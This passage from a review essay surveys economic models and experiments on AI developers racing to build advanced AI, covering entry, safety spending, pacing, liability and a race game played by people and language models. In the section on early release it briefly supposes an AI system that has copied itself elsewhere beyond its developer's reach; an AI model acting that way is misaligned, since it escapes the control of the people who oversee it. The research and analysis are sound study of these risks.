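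Armstrong and colleagues also fix the number of teams in advance, so no team decides whether to enter. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), competitors must pay for research whether or not they win, and only the most competitive teams take part in a winner-takes-all race, so the number of racers is unlikely to be very large. This would limit the damage from entry, but it also suggests that the teams that do enter pose the greatest threat to incumbents.

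### More firms and more resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of getting to AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays the arrival of AGI.

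In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, spreading a fixed pool of industry resources over more firms puts a larger share of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. The effect is in the same direction as in the N-firm illustration. They also find that AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that achieves it if the number of firms is below a critical level, and a negative one if it is above that level, though the firms race even then.

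A firm may race to build a technology with a negative expected value if it expects a rival to build it otherwise. Dziuda gives essentially this explanation in an article from UChicago Harris (2026). As an invented example, suppose that safe success is worth 8 to the winner, that every firm loses 10 in a catastrophe, and that any winner has a 50% chance of causing one. The expected value of winning is 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 10 = −1. A firm that stays out while a rival wins expects −5, because it gets nothing from success and still bears the catastrophe. Each firm would therefore rather win than let a rival win, although every firm would be better off at 0 if nobody built the technology.

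The argument assumes that somebody else will build AGI anyway. That is reasonable for a small start-up, whose withdrawal would hardly change when AGI arrives, but less so for a leading developer, whose withdrawal might delay AGI and give everyone more time for safety research.

Tan's *The Suicide Region* studies a related puzzle about rivalry between countries. The United States and China are accelerating AI investment while acknowledging that it could lead to catastrophe, even though under ordinary investment theory extreme uncertainty about a technology is a reason to wait. Tan explains their behaviour as a contest to pre-empt each other, in which the losses from failure can far exceed the money invested.

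The critical size also determines how extra resources affect risk. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. If the number of firms is below the critical size, it can also lower the risk, because each firm can invest more in both safety and speed. Above that size, it raises the risk. A policy that makes chips scarcer could therefore raise the risk in an industry with few firms and lower it in one with many. To apply this to frontier AI, a regulator would need to know whether the industry is above or below the critical size, which depends on what developers expect to gain from AGI and to lose in a catastrophe, and both are hard to observe.

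Entry isn't always harmful in this model. According to UChicago Harris, a government-backed project that puts safety ahead of speed could offer a safer route to AGI and lead private firms to behave more cautiously. The entrant's motives matter here as much as the number of firms, which is a problem for forecasts based only on that number.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager reach another ambiguous result about resources, for a technical reason. Their developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Performance p and safety s follow

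p = B·X_p^β and s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ),

where X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute for each purpose, and A and B are constants. The exponents α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more capable. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance.

If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, the factor is about 0.71, so the bigger project is less safe despite twice the safety budget. If θ is instead 0.5, the factor is about 1.19 and the bigger project is safer. With identical developers, a higher compute price therefore makes the outcome safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

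Measuring safety investment in money or chips can mislead, because a developer can double its safety spending from one generation of models to the next and still not keep up with the growing danger.

Jensen and colleagues also let a government or cloud provider charge developers different prices for compute. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because that developer can win comfortably and still pay for safety. Smaller subsidies are riskier. If safety gets much harder as performance rises, cheap compute for a trailing developer narrows the gap and encourages both sides to skimp on safety. Even subsidising a developer that is somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes the outcome less safe.

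A cloud company that backs a promising neolab could have this effect without intending it. But the model has no entry or exit, so a subsidy in it can only strengthen an existing competitor. Jensen and colleagues also acknowledge that how safety scales with compute has been studied far less than how performance does. The main result depends on the value of θ, which is unknown.

### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else to go first

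*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) defines a "race to the bottom" as a situation in which two firms both release their technology early, although their joint profits would be highest if neither did. This is more precise than the usual meaning, which is little more than "competition with bad results". Under this definition, the firms hurt themselves, apart from any harm to the public.

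Each firm's technology is unsafe with probability λ. A safe technology earns a monopolist 1 in each period, and an unsafe one costs it L in liability. A firm can release in the first period and find out at once whether its technology is safe, or it can test privately and release in the second period if the test finds nothing. The test detects an unsafe technology with probability β. A firm that releases a safe technology in the first period keeps a market share k, greater than one half, if its rival enters later. The two technologies' risks have a correlation ρ, because developers use similar methods and may share flaws.

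The simplest case has perfect tests, so waiting reveals everything that an early release would. Early release then has an immediate expected payoff of

E_s = (1 − λ) − λL,

which Choi and his co-authors assume to be negative. It also brings a future gain from getting ahead of the rival,

E_p = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − 1/2),

where δ is the weight of the second period relative to the first.

The outcome depends on the first-mover advantage. As an invented example, let λ = 0.2, L = 4.5, δ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. Then E_s is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. If the first mover keeps 70% of the market, E_p is 0.144, which more than covers the loss. Each firm releases early whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if both had waited.

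If the first mover keeps only 60%, E_p falls to 0.072. A firm would no longer release alone, because it would bear the whole loss of 0.1. But if the other firm releases too, they share the market and the loss, so each loses only 0.05. There are now two equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both rush because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call the second a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out (FOMO). At 55%, E_p is 0.036 and both wait.

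In the middle case, the outcome depends on what firms believe about each other. A believable promise to wait could therefore prevent a race, but not at 70%, where each firm prefers to release early even if its rival waits.

The correlation between the risks also affects E_p. At a market share of 65%, E_p is 0.096 if the risks are independent and 0.12 if they are identical, which puts it above the threshold of 0.1. Similar technologies are more likely to be safe together, so a firm that waits is more likely to face a successful rival later. An entrant with a really different design would reduce this pressure, at least when tests are perfect, but a neolab that copies its founders' former employer would not.

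With imperfect tests, the opposite problem can appear. If the technologies share the same risks, each firm can learn from the other's release whether its own product is safe, so each would like the other to release first. Sometimes only one firm or neither releases early, although joint profits would be highest if both did. Choi and colleagues call this *insufficient entry*, meaning too few early releases by two existing firms rather than too few start-ups.

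For a given first-mover advantage, the outcome as danger grows is first a race to the bottom and then insufficient entry. At still higher levels of danger, no firm would release the technology early, with or without competition. Better tests can make a race to the bottom more or less likely.

Liability law can correct part of the problem. If society would lose D in a disaster and consumers gain C for every 1 of profit, liability of L = D/(1 + C) makes a single firm release at the socially best time. With D = 30 and C = 2, L should be 10. Under the same rule, two competing firms would still release too early to take each other's market share.

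The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period and do no further harm. This is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it fits poorly for a system that has copied itself elsewhere or helped someone make a weapon, because the firm would discover the danger too late to prevent the harm. The model also assumes that the firms differ only in luck. Neither has an established product or a reputation, so the model explains why rivals rush but not whether an entrant would rush more than an incumbent.

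### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate whether and by how much developers would slow down if they stopped competing for commercial leadership. The labs in his model are in a "takeoff period", which runs from an AI system that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the business of all of them.

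Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up, and Gan calculates how much each extra month would reduce the hazard, which is the accumulated danger over the whole period. He then asks how large the reduction must be before a lab accepts the delay. If all labs waited together under a common rule, the required reduction would be r, the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. A lab acting alone requires

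Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

The first term is N times r because one lab's delay makes only its own work safer. With three labs, a delay by one removes a third of the hazard that a joint delay would remove, but that lab still gives up a full month. The rest of the expression accounts for the lab's fear of losing the prize to a rival. Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, which gives 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. This is 33 times the requirement under a common rule.

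| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

If the table is read literally, a prize awarded by lottery would cut the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. But Gan shows that this share depends on the order in which the changes are made. If each lab first has to count the full hazard of its own research, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is about 65%, but it falls to 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%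 instead of 75%.

These percentages deserve little weight as forecasts. The 75% risk and the 18-month takeoff come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose κ so that three competing labs would spend exactly half of their compute on research, which builds a strong contest into the result. It is hard to imagine anyone agreeing to a common rule that left capability research with about one chip in 1,700. The direction of the result is more informative. In this model, a shared danger alone cannot explain very fast racing, so the prize must explain part of it.

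The effect of entry depends partly on how Gan models hazard. In the table, the industry's hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds its own fixed hazard, research shares can fall as labs join. Total risk still rises in his calculations for one to five labs, but he doesn't claim that it always would.

Gan is pessimistic about restraint by a single lab. If one of the three labs adopts the common-rule share of 0.06%, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a rule for all three would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful because, in their model, a credible commitment by one firm leads its competitors to slow down.

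Gan gives a condition that helps show where the disagreement lies. With N labs, rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each lab keeps whether it wins or not, and by speeding up if it is less. The threshold is 3 for three labs, 8 for four and 15 for five, so a lone pledge is more likely to make others go faster in a more crowded field. This fits Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic as a company that will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

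In Gan's model, when every lab's safety share rises from 5% to 25% of compute, the labs respond by raising their research share to 75%. The risk falls from 75% to about 54%, compared with about 4% for the same safety share under a common rule. He therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. In his model, the accord could reduce risk through better safety work, but each lab would gain as much from speed as before.

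Gan sets the safety share himself rather than letting the labs choose it, because their payoff includes no income from customers and they would move all customer compute into safety. His results therefore concern pacing, which is only one part of safety investment. Each lab also chooses a single research share and keeps it, unlike the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which react to being ahead or behind.

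### When customers punish accidents

A firm that competes on safety has a reason to spend more when rivals appear. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The chatbot saves money but sometimes gives unqualified legal advice, which damages the agency's reputation. Both the supplier and the agencies can pay for more safety training.

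An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b/n^β,

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of errors in an untrained one, n is the effective amount of safety data, and β measures how easily the model learns. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the cost of accidents.

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it expands and takes customers from its rivals. Because each agency ignores the effect on its rivals' profits, competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. Firms in Gan's model also try to take customers from each other, but there it makes them hurry. Whether competition helps or harms safety therefore depends on whether firms win customers by having fewer accidents or by moving faster.

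The supplier, by contrast, may spend too little on safety training, because the training helps all the agencies but the supplier recovers only part of that benefit when it bargains over fees. Frontier developers resemble the supplier mainly when other companies build products on their models. They are closer to the agencies when they run a chatbot under their own name, since an embarrassing answer then hurts them directly.

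Tsoy finds that legal minimum standards raise safety spending, although strict ones reduce profits and could drive the supplier out of the market. His main model has only one supplier, so it cannot show how a frontier incumbent would react to an entrant. It also assumes that extra safety data never makes the AI less useful, which removes the conflict between safety and usefulness that is central to the racing models.

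He explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, which is probably the most important limit. Customers notice a rude or incompetent chatbot and can switch to another. But they can't tell when a developer has reduced the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%, and the developer may be unable to prove it. Competition could therefore improve everyday reliability while still pushing developers to underinvest in preventing the rarest and worst dangers so they can get ahead.

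### Reputation and the barrier to entry

An incumbent that must be safer than an entrant may be easier to beat. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) observe that a well-known company faces more public and regulatory scrutiny than a new one. If safety and performance conflict, the incumbent has to give up some performance that the entrant can keep.

The formal model replaces language models with linear regression, a statistical method that fits a weighted sum to data. One set of weights gives the best performance and another gives the best safety. Each company labels part of its data according to the first set and the rest according to the second, then trains on the mixture. It chooses the mixture that performs best within its limit on safety violations, which is stricter for the incumbent. The *market-entry threshold* is the least data the entrant needs to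 perform at least as well as the incumbent.

The entrant needs only a finite amount of data, even if the incumbent has infinite data. Past a certain point, more data doesn't help the incumbent, because the safety limit causes its remaining performance loss. The entrant needs more data if safety and performance are closely aligned, because the incumbent then sacrifices less performance to meet the limit.

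When the incumbent has a large but finite amount of data, the amount the entrant needs grows more slowly than the incumbent's stock. In a setting based on measurements of language models, the entrant's requirement grows first in proportion to the incumbent's data, then as the 0.75 power of that data, and eventually stops growing. In the second stage, if the incumbent's data grows 16-fold, the entrant's requirement grows only 8-fold.

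Jagadeesan and colleagues also examine an entrant that has its own safety limit. The entrant can still enter the market with finite data if its limit is looser than the incumbent's, but the amount of data it needs rises steeply as the two limits get closer. In their language-model setting, halving the difference between the limits multiplies the data needed by roughly 8 when the difference is larger and by roughly 15 when it is smaller.

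Azoulay and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion, that experience with testing and oversight would protect incumbents. The disagreement is mostly about who has to comply. Rules and public anger help entrants if they fall only on large companies, but if everyone must meet the same standard, entrants lose that advantage and incumbents benefit from their experience.

A stricter limit for incumbents makes the current leader safer but also makes it more likely that a less careful company will replace it. Expected safety could therefore fall even if the leader never relaxes its own standards.

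However, the advantage is probably smaller for entry at the frontier than the model suggests. The threshold is an amount of data and leaves out the chips and money that an entrant would need. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that compliance rules often target models trained with more resources. A small company with a small model may escape these rules, but an entrant that trains a model large enough to open a new tier would face the same rules as the incumbent before it had comparable revenue.

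## Whether leaders or followers take more risk

Every entrant starts as a follower. If followers take more risk than leaders, an entrant is more dangerous while it catches up, whatever its founders think about safety, and so is an incumbent that has lost its lead. Most of the racing models so far can't test this, because each firm sets its speed once and can't change it after pulling ahead or falling behind.

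### A leader that stops and a follower that doesn't

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (their maximum). A *safety threshold*, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' maximum. A disaster can happen only while the leader is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The *hazard* λ is the rate at which disasters arrive during that time, so a hazard of 0.05 a year means roughly a 5% chance of disaster within a year above the threshold.

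A firm's profit is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together.

The danger depends only on the leader's capability, so until the follower draws level, it can raise its profit by developing faster without adding to the danger. In what Fudenberg and Koh call the *pacing profile*, the follower therefore races. The leader advances to a chosen distance (possibly zero) above the threshold, then stops until the threshold or the follower catches up. Once the two firms are level and on the threshold, both advance at speed g.

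Some illustrative numbers show when two level firms would want to pace. Let α − β be 0.10, let g be 0.5, and let the firms discount future profits at r = 0.15 a year. If both pace from the threshold, their profits grow at half of 0.10 with no danger. In multiples of current annual profit, pacing is worth

1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10.

If both race, profits grow at the full 0.10, but the firms may lose everything. With a constant hazard, racing is worth

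1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(0.05 + λ).

That is 12.5 at a hazard of 0.03 and 7.7 at 0.08. The firms' shared preference switches at a hazard of 0.05, which equals the extra growth from racing, (1 − g)(α − β). Below that level both firms would rather race, so they have no coordination problem. The public might still disagree, since the firms count a disaster only as lost profit.

When the hazard λ is above 0.05, both firms prefer pacing, but they may race anyway. Suppose the leader expects its rival to race whatever happens. If the leader slows to speed g, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the hazard for a while. The rival's progress doesn't affect this choice because it happens either way. The leader keeps racing unless λ exceeds (1 − g)α, so this second cutoff depends on α itself, not just on α − β.

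| Equilibrium, with g = 0.5 | Weak rivalry (α = 0.12, β = 0.02) | Strong rivalry (α = 0.20, β = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Only racing | Hazard below 0.05 | Hazard below 0.05 |
| Racing and pacing both possible | 0.05 to 0.06 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Only pacing | Above 0.06 | Above 0.10 |

At a hazard of 0.08, weak rivals would stop racing, but strong rivals might continue even though each would get 7.7 instead of 10. The band where both outcomes are possible has a width of (1 − g)β, so it grows with the harm that a rival's progress does. Within this band, the same two firms could race or pace depending on what each expects of the other, so an observer who saw them racing could not conclude that they cared less about disaster than a pair that paced.

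A leader's temptation to race can be small. In one numerical example in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader whose rival never slows down gets 0.3448 per unit of initial profit by racing at once. It gets 0.3396, about 1.5% less, by pacing until its rival catches up and then racing.

Firms above the threshold also have to start close enough to it to stop. At a hazard of 0.08, the paper's formulas imply that two level firms would stop only if safety could catch up within about 2.3 years. With a longer wait, they would face the danger for too long and give up too much growth. An industry that is already far past the threshold may therefore keep racing at a hazard that would have made it pace from the start.

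When the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If g rises to 0.8, the strong rivals' cutoffs fall from 0.05 and 0.10 to 0.02 and 0.04, and a hazard of 0.08 is enough to rule out permanent racing. Safety research then makes firms' models less dangerous and also makes the firms more willing to wait.

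But neither firm pays for that research. The threshold rises by itself, so the model covers how fast firms develop but not how much they spend on safety. Because development is also free in the model, the follower is more eager to develop than a real entrant that has to raise billions of dollars to catch up.

### Hidden progress and late news

In another version of the model, a firm sees its rival's capability only when the rival deploys it, after a lag L. Both firms promise to pace and to race forever if they see the other break the promise. A firm that cheats can then build a lead of (1 − g)L before anyone notices. With the strong-rivalry numbers and a hazard of 0.08, cheating is worth

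12.5 − 4.8e^(−0.08L),

which rises from 7.7 with no lag to 10, the value of pacing, at a lag of about 8.2 years. At a hazard of 0.06, the longest lag that still supports pacing is about 2.1 years, and at 0.052 it is about five months. Above 0.10 pacing can survive any lag, and below 0.05 it can't survive at all.

The exact lags depend on invented numbers and are no guide to frontier AI, but the finding that secrecy does the most damage when firms only slightly prefer pacing does carry over. Frontier developers may have to guess how advanced their rivals' internal systems are. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators track internal progress, and give METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon measure, as an example. This would shorten the lag, though racing remains possible at every lag.

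The model probably understates the danger of hidden systems. In it, an AI system creates neither profit nor danger before deployment, but a real developer can use an unreleased system inside the company.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that cannot restart development once they stop. The danger comes from building more capable technology, so it ends when both firms stop building, even though they keep using what they have. The firm that stops first becomes the follower, and its rival decides how much further to go. Each firm would therefore prefer to stop second.

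If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both will have stopped by the point at which a firm would stop even if it expected its rival to stay where it is. In one example, two firms split a prize that grows with their technology. They stop when the hazard reaches 0.3 if they always split the prize evenly. If the more advanced firm gets a larger share, competition over shares alone raises the hazard at which they stop to somewhere between about 0.43 and 0.8.

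The limit can disappear when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. In a second example, racing forever becomes an equilibrium if learning this takes more than 15 units of time on average, and disaster is then eventually certain. But the hazard in this example is so high that racing firms survive for only one unit on average, so they would have to be almost unable to observe each other for this to happen.

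Faster news does not always help firms avoid disaster. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose each firm fears its rival may be "crazy", meaning that it will never stop. If news arrives quickly, a firm can keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and lose little by waiting. When both firms reason this way, neither stops. In the same example, if each firm gives the other about an 8% chance of being rational, they can still stop together when news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. Between roughly 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below 0.6, news travels fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

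Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would back a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed that he would prefer that, but doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement. Their answers are consistent with a firm that wants to stop only if its rivals do, but such statements are easy to make, and what developers did when they had the chance to pause is better evidence.

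### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

A firm may know that its rival is still racing without knowing how capable the rival is. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities made the race more dangerous. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) attributes this result to the assumption that the better performer always wins, however small its advantage.

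They add luck by giving each race a *decisiveness*, which measures how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of victory. A common formula for the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where d is its lead and m is the decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 5 and a 99% chance when m is 50. The model by Armstrong and colleagues corresponds to an infinite m, where any lead guarantees victory.

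Learning how close a rival is can raise or lower the risk. Firms that discover they are far apart compete less, and firms that discover they are close cut more corners. In a very decisive race, the second effect is stronger, so public knowledge raises the risk. In a noisier race, Emery and colleagues find that the first effect is usually stronger. An incumbent's reaction to an entrant should therefore depend on how close the entrant is, and news that the entrant is still far behind should make the incumbent more careful.

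Followers skimp on safety more than leaders do in this model. Luck has a mixed effect on the resulting danger, because it lets careless followers win more often but also reduces what they gain from carelessness.

Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's safety matters too, the race becomes more dangerous because the outcome depends more on the firm that cuts more corners, and because each firm is tempted to rely on the other's precautions. Their paper is a preliminary draft, and details may have changed in the revised version published in a journal in 2024.

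The draft and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* disagree about whether a follower can do harm. The answer probably depends on the kind of danger. If the worst risks appear only in the most capable system, a careless follower adds little risk until it takes the lead. If a somewhat weaker model can already help someone make a weapon, a follower with poor safeguards can cause a disaster without leading.

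### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of paid online participants played as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately, earning 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe rival. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had taken more steps by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

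Choosing Unsafe also brought a risk of a setback. A player's risk was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner or tied player who suffered a setback lost all their earnings from the race. Losers faced no setback.

These rules reward a narrow win. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59. A player who always plays Unsafe wins 121.6 but has only a 10% chance of keeping it, for an average of about 12. A player who plays Unsafe once wins 110.4 with a 10% risk of losing it, for an average of about 99. A player who has no hope of winning can play Unsafe without risk. The game therefore gives a hopeless follower a reason to be reckless that real developers may not have, because a company in third place can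 still be ruined if its model causes an accident.

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the share of Unsafe choices was 56.4% at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. They also expected a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not.

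The researchers added the 10% risk group after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. Unsafe play was higher in this group, at 64.0%. One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the reported averages show less Unsafe play at the two higher risks. The comparison is unreliable because the groups played at different times between June 2024 and July 2025, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. The differences between the groups are not significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics.

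The finding in the paper's title, about falling behind, comes from exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns after the planned tests had failed. The main coefficient, −0.296, applies when both players chose Safe in the previous round, and means that each step of lead is associated with about 26% lower odds of playing Unsafe. Its p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real association, is 0.048, just below the customary limit of 0.05. The regression controls for each player's first move. Without that control, the coefficient is −0.238 and p rises to 0.113.

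The sign also depends on what the players did in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients from the more favourable regression gives the following pattern.

| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Change in the log-odds of Unsafe play per step of lead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.30 |
| Safe | Unsafe | −0.08 |
| Unsafe | Safe | +0.17 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +0.21 |

Players who had just played Unsafe did so again slightly more often when they were ahead. Simpler regressions that estimate one effect of being ahead for all situations also give a positive coefficient, though it is not significant at the 5% level. The data therefore suggest at most that people who have been playing safely may become more willing to take risks when they fall behind, which is too limited a finding to support the general claim that falling behind drives unsafe development.

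The evidence on rivals' moves is firmer. In the full regression, a player's odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe (p = 0.002). The association is positive in every version of the regression that includes the rival's previous move. This finding is also exploratory, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting it as causal, because each choice depends on everything both players have done before.

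Winners were on average less safe than losers. The rules nearly guarantee this. Unsafe moves cover more ground, so players who choose them often are more likely to finish ahead. The difference is therefore weak evidence about how a lead changed players' behaviour, including whether followers take more risk.

### The same race with language models

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the two-player game with seven language models. They first reran the earlier regressions on the public data and reproduced the main coefficients almost exactly, including −0.295 for race position. This confirms the earlier calculations, but reanalyzing the same data cannot make an exploratory result more reliable.

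Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4-nano 54%, and the Gemini models between 73% and 83%. Even where averages were similar, behaviour differed, because people's choices varied widely at every level of risk while each model's stayed within a narrow range. Claude Opus 5 also responded to risk much more sharply than people did, playing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

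Winning models were also less safe, by about 20 percentage points, compared with 16 among people. This could again be because Unsafe moves are faster.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. When the prompt described no personality, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt gave it a risk-seeking personality, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. The researchers suspect this reversal occurred because players that often chose Unsafe moved into the lead, rather than because leading made them take more risks. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time regardless of its position.

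The personality described in the prompt had far more influence than the position. Changing it from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Language models are therefore poor stand-ins for companies in this game, because an experimenter can get almost any level of risk by rewriting one sentence of the prompt.

It is also unclear whether the models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly predicted how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. This model was not one of the seven players, which may have understood the game better, since several are much newer. The result is a reason to test each player's understanding before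 explaining its choices as strategy.

### From two players to firms

In both experiments, a careless winner could lose its own earnings but could not harm its rival or anyone else. The experiments therefore leave out the externality in the racing models and measure how people and AI models gamble for a prize. People might be more careful if a setback also wiped out the other player's money, or less careful if they could rely on the other player's caution.

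Each player in a two-person game also has only one rival, and sees that rival's last move and progress exactly. An AI developer watches several competitors, has to guess what they are doing internally, and makes decisions through managers, boards and investors, with billions of dollars at stake. Adding rivals can change the incentives even if nothing else changes.

Neither game has an entrant, because all the players start together. A better test would give a randomly chosen player a head start, let another join late, and include a disaster that harms every player. Choosing the leader at random would separate the effect of leading from the habits that put a player in the lead. Varying the size of the head start would show whether a leader becomes less careful as a challenger gets nearer, which is closer to the question about incumbents.

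Researchers cannot randomly assign leads in frontier AI, so the order of events matters more than it would in an experiment. They learn more from comparing the same developer before and after a rival's move than from comparing leaders with followers. Suppose a developer in second place skips a month of testing and takes the lead as a result. Researchers who compared developers after the release would record a careless leader, although the developer was a follower when it skipped the tests.

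## Evidence from other industries

The disk drive and camera industries have longer records than AI of which firms led when the technology changed. Studies of airlines, banks, hospitals and vehicle-testing stations offer evidence on whether competition or financial trouble makes firms less careful. Only the vehicle-testing research compares entrants with incumbents on safety.

### Why leading firms fell behind

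Henderson and Clark (1990) spent two years studying the companies that made photolithographic aligners, machines that position a circuit pattern over a silicon wafer so that light can print it. They found that in nearly every case, the established firm invested heavily in the next generation of equipment and had very little success with it. One of these firms, Kasper, made aligners that held the pattern against the wafer. The next generation left a tiny gap between the two, and setting that gap accurately depended on how the rest of the machine worked. Kasper's version never worked well. When Canon brought out a successful one, Kasper's engineers dismissed it as a copy of theirs.

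Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, distinguished how much these firms spent on research from how productive that research was. As economic theory predicts, established firms invested more than entrants in incremental innovation (improvements to existing designs). But when they tried to exploit radical innovation, their research was significantly less productive than the entrants'. Henderson warns that testing economic incentives alone will give spurious or noisy results if firms also differ in how well they use their money. Forecasts that rank AI developers by budget could mislead for the same reason.

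Christensen (1997), in *The Innovator's Dilemma*, studied disk drives because new generations came quickly. Drives shrank from 14 inches across to 8, then 5.25, then 3.5. Each smaller drive at first stored too little for existing customers, so manufacturers sold it to makers of smaller computers. Two-thirds of the companies that made 14-inch drives never introduced an 8-inch model, and the others were about two years late. These companies had the engineers to build smaller drives, but Christensen argues that they held back because their best customers did not want them.

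Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied the same industry from 1981 to 1998 and put more weight on the firms' own profits. He estimated a model in which each manufacturer decides when to innovate, given its costs, its existing sales and what it expects its rivals to do. Removing one motive from the model gives an estimate of how far incumbents would have lagged behind entrants without it. Incumbents lagged even though they had strong reasons to pre-empt their rivals and could innovate at substantially lower cost than entrants. The fear of displacing their own sales explains at least 57% of the gap. An earlier draft (Igami 2013) put the figure at 51%, so the exact number depends on how the model is specified.

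Igami's result shows that competition does not always prevent incumbents from hesitating, since the disk-drive makers hesitated despite having close rivals. November's cluster of flagship releases suggests that any such hesitation among the leading AI developers is short, though it could be longer for a new kind of product that threatens a main source of income.

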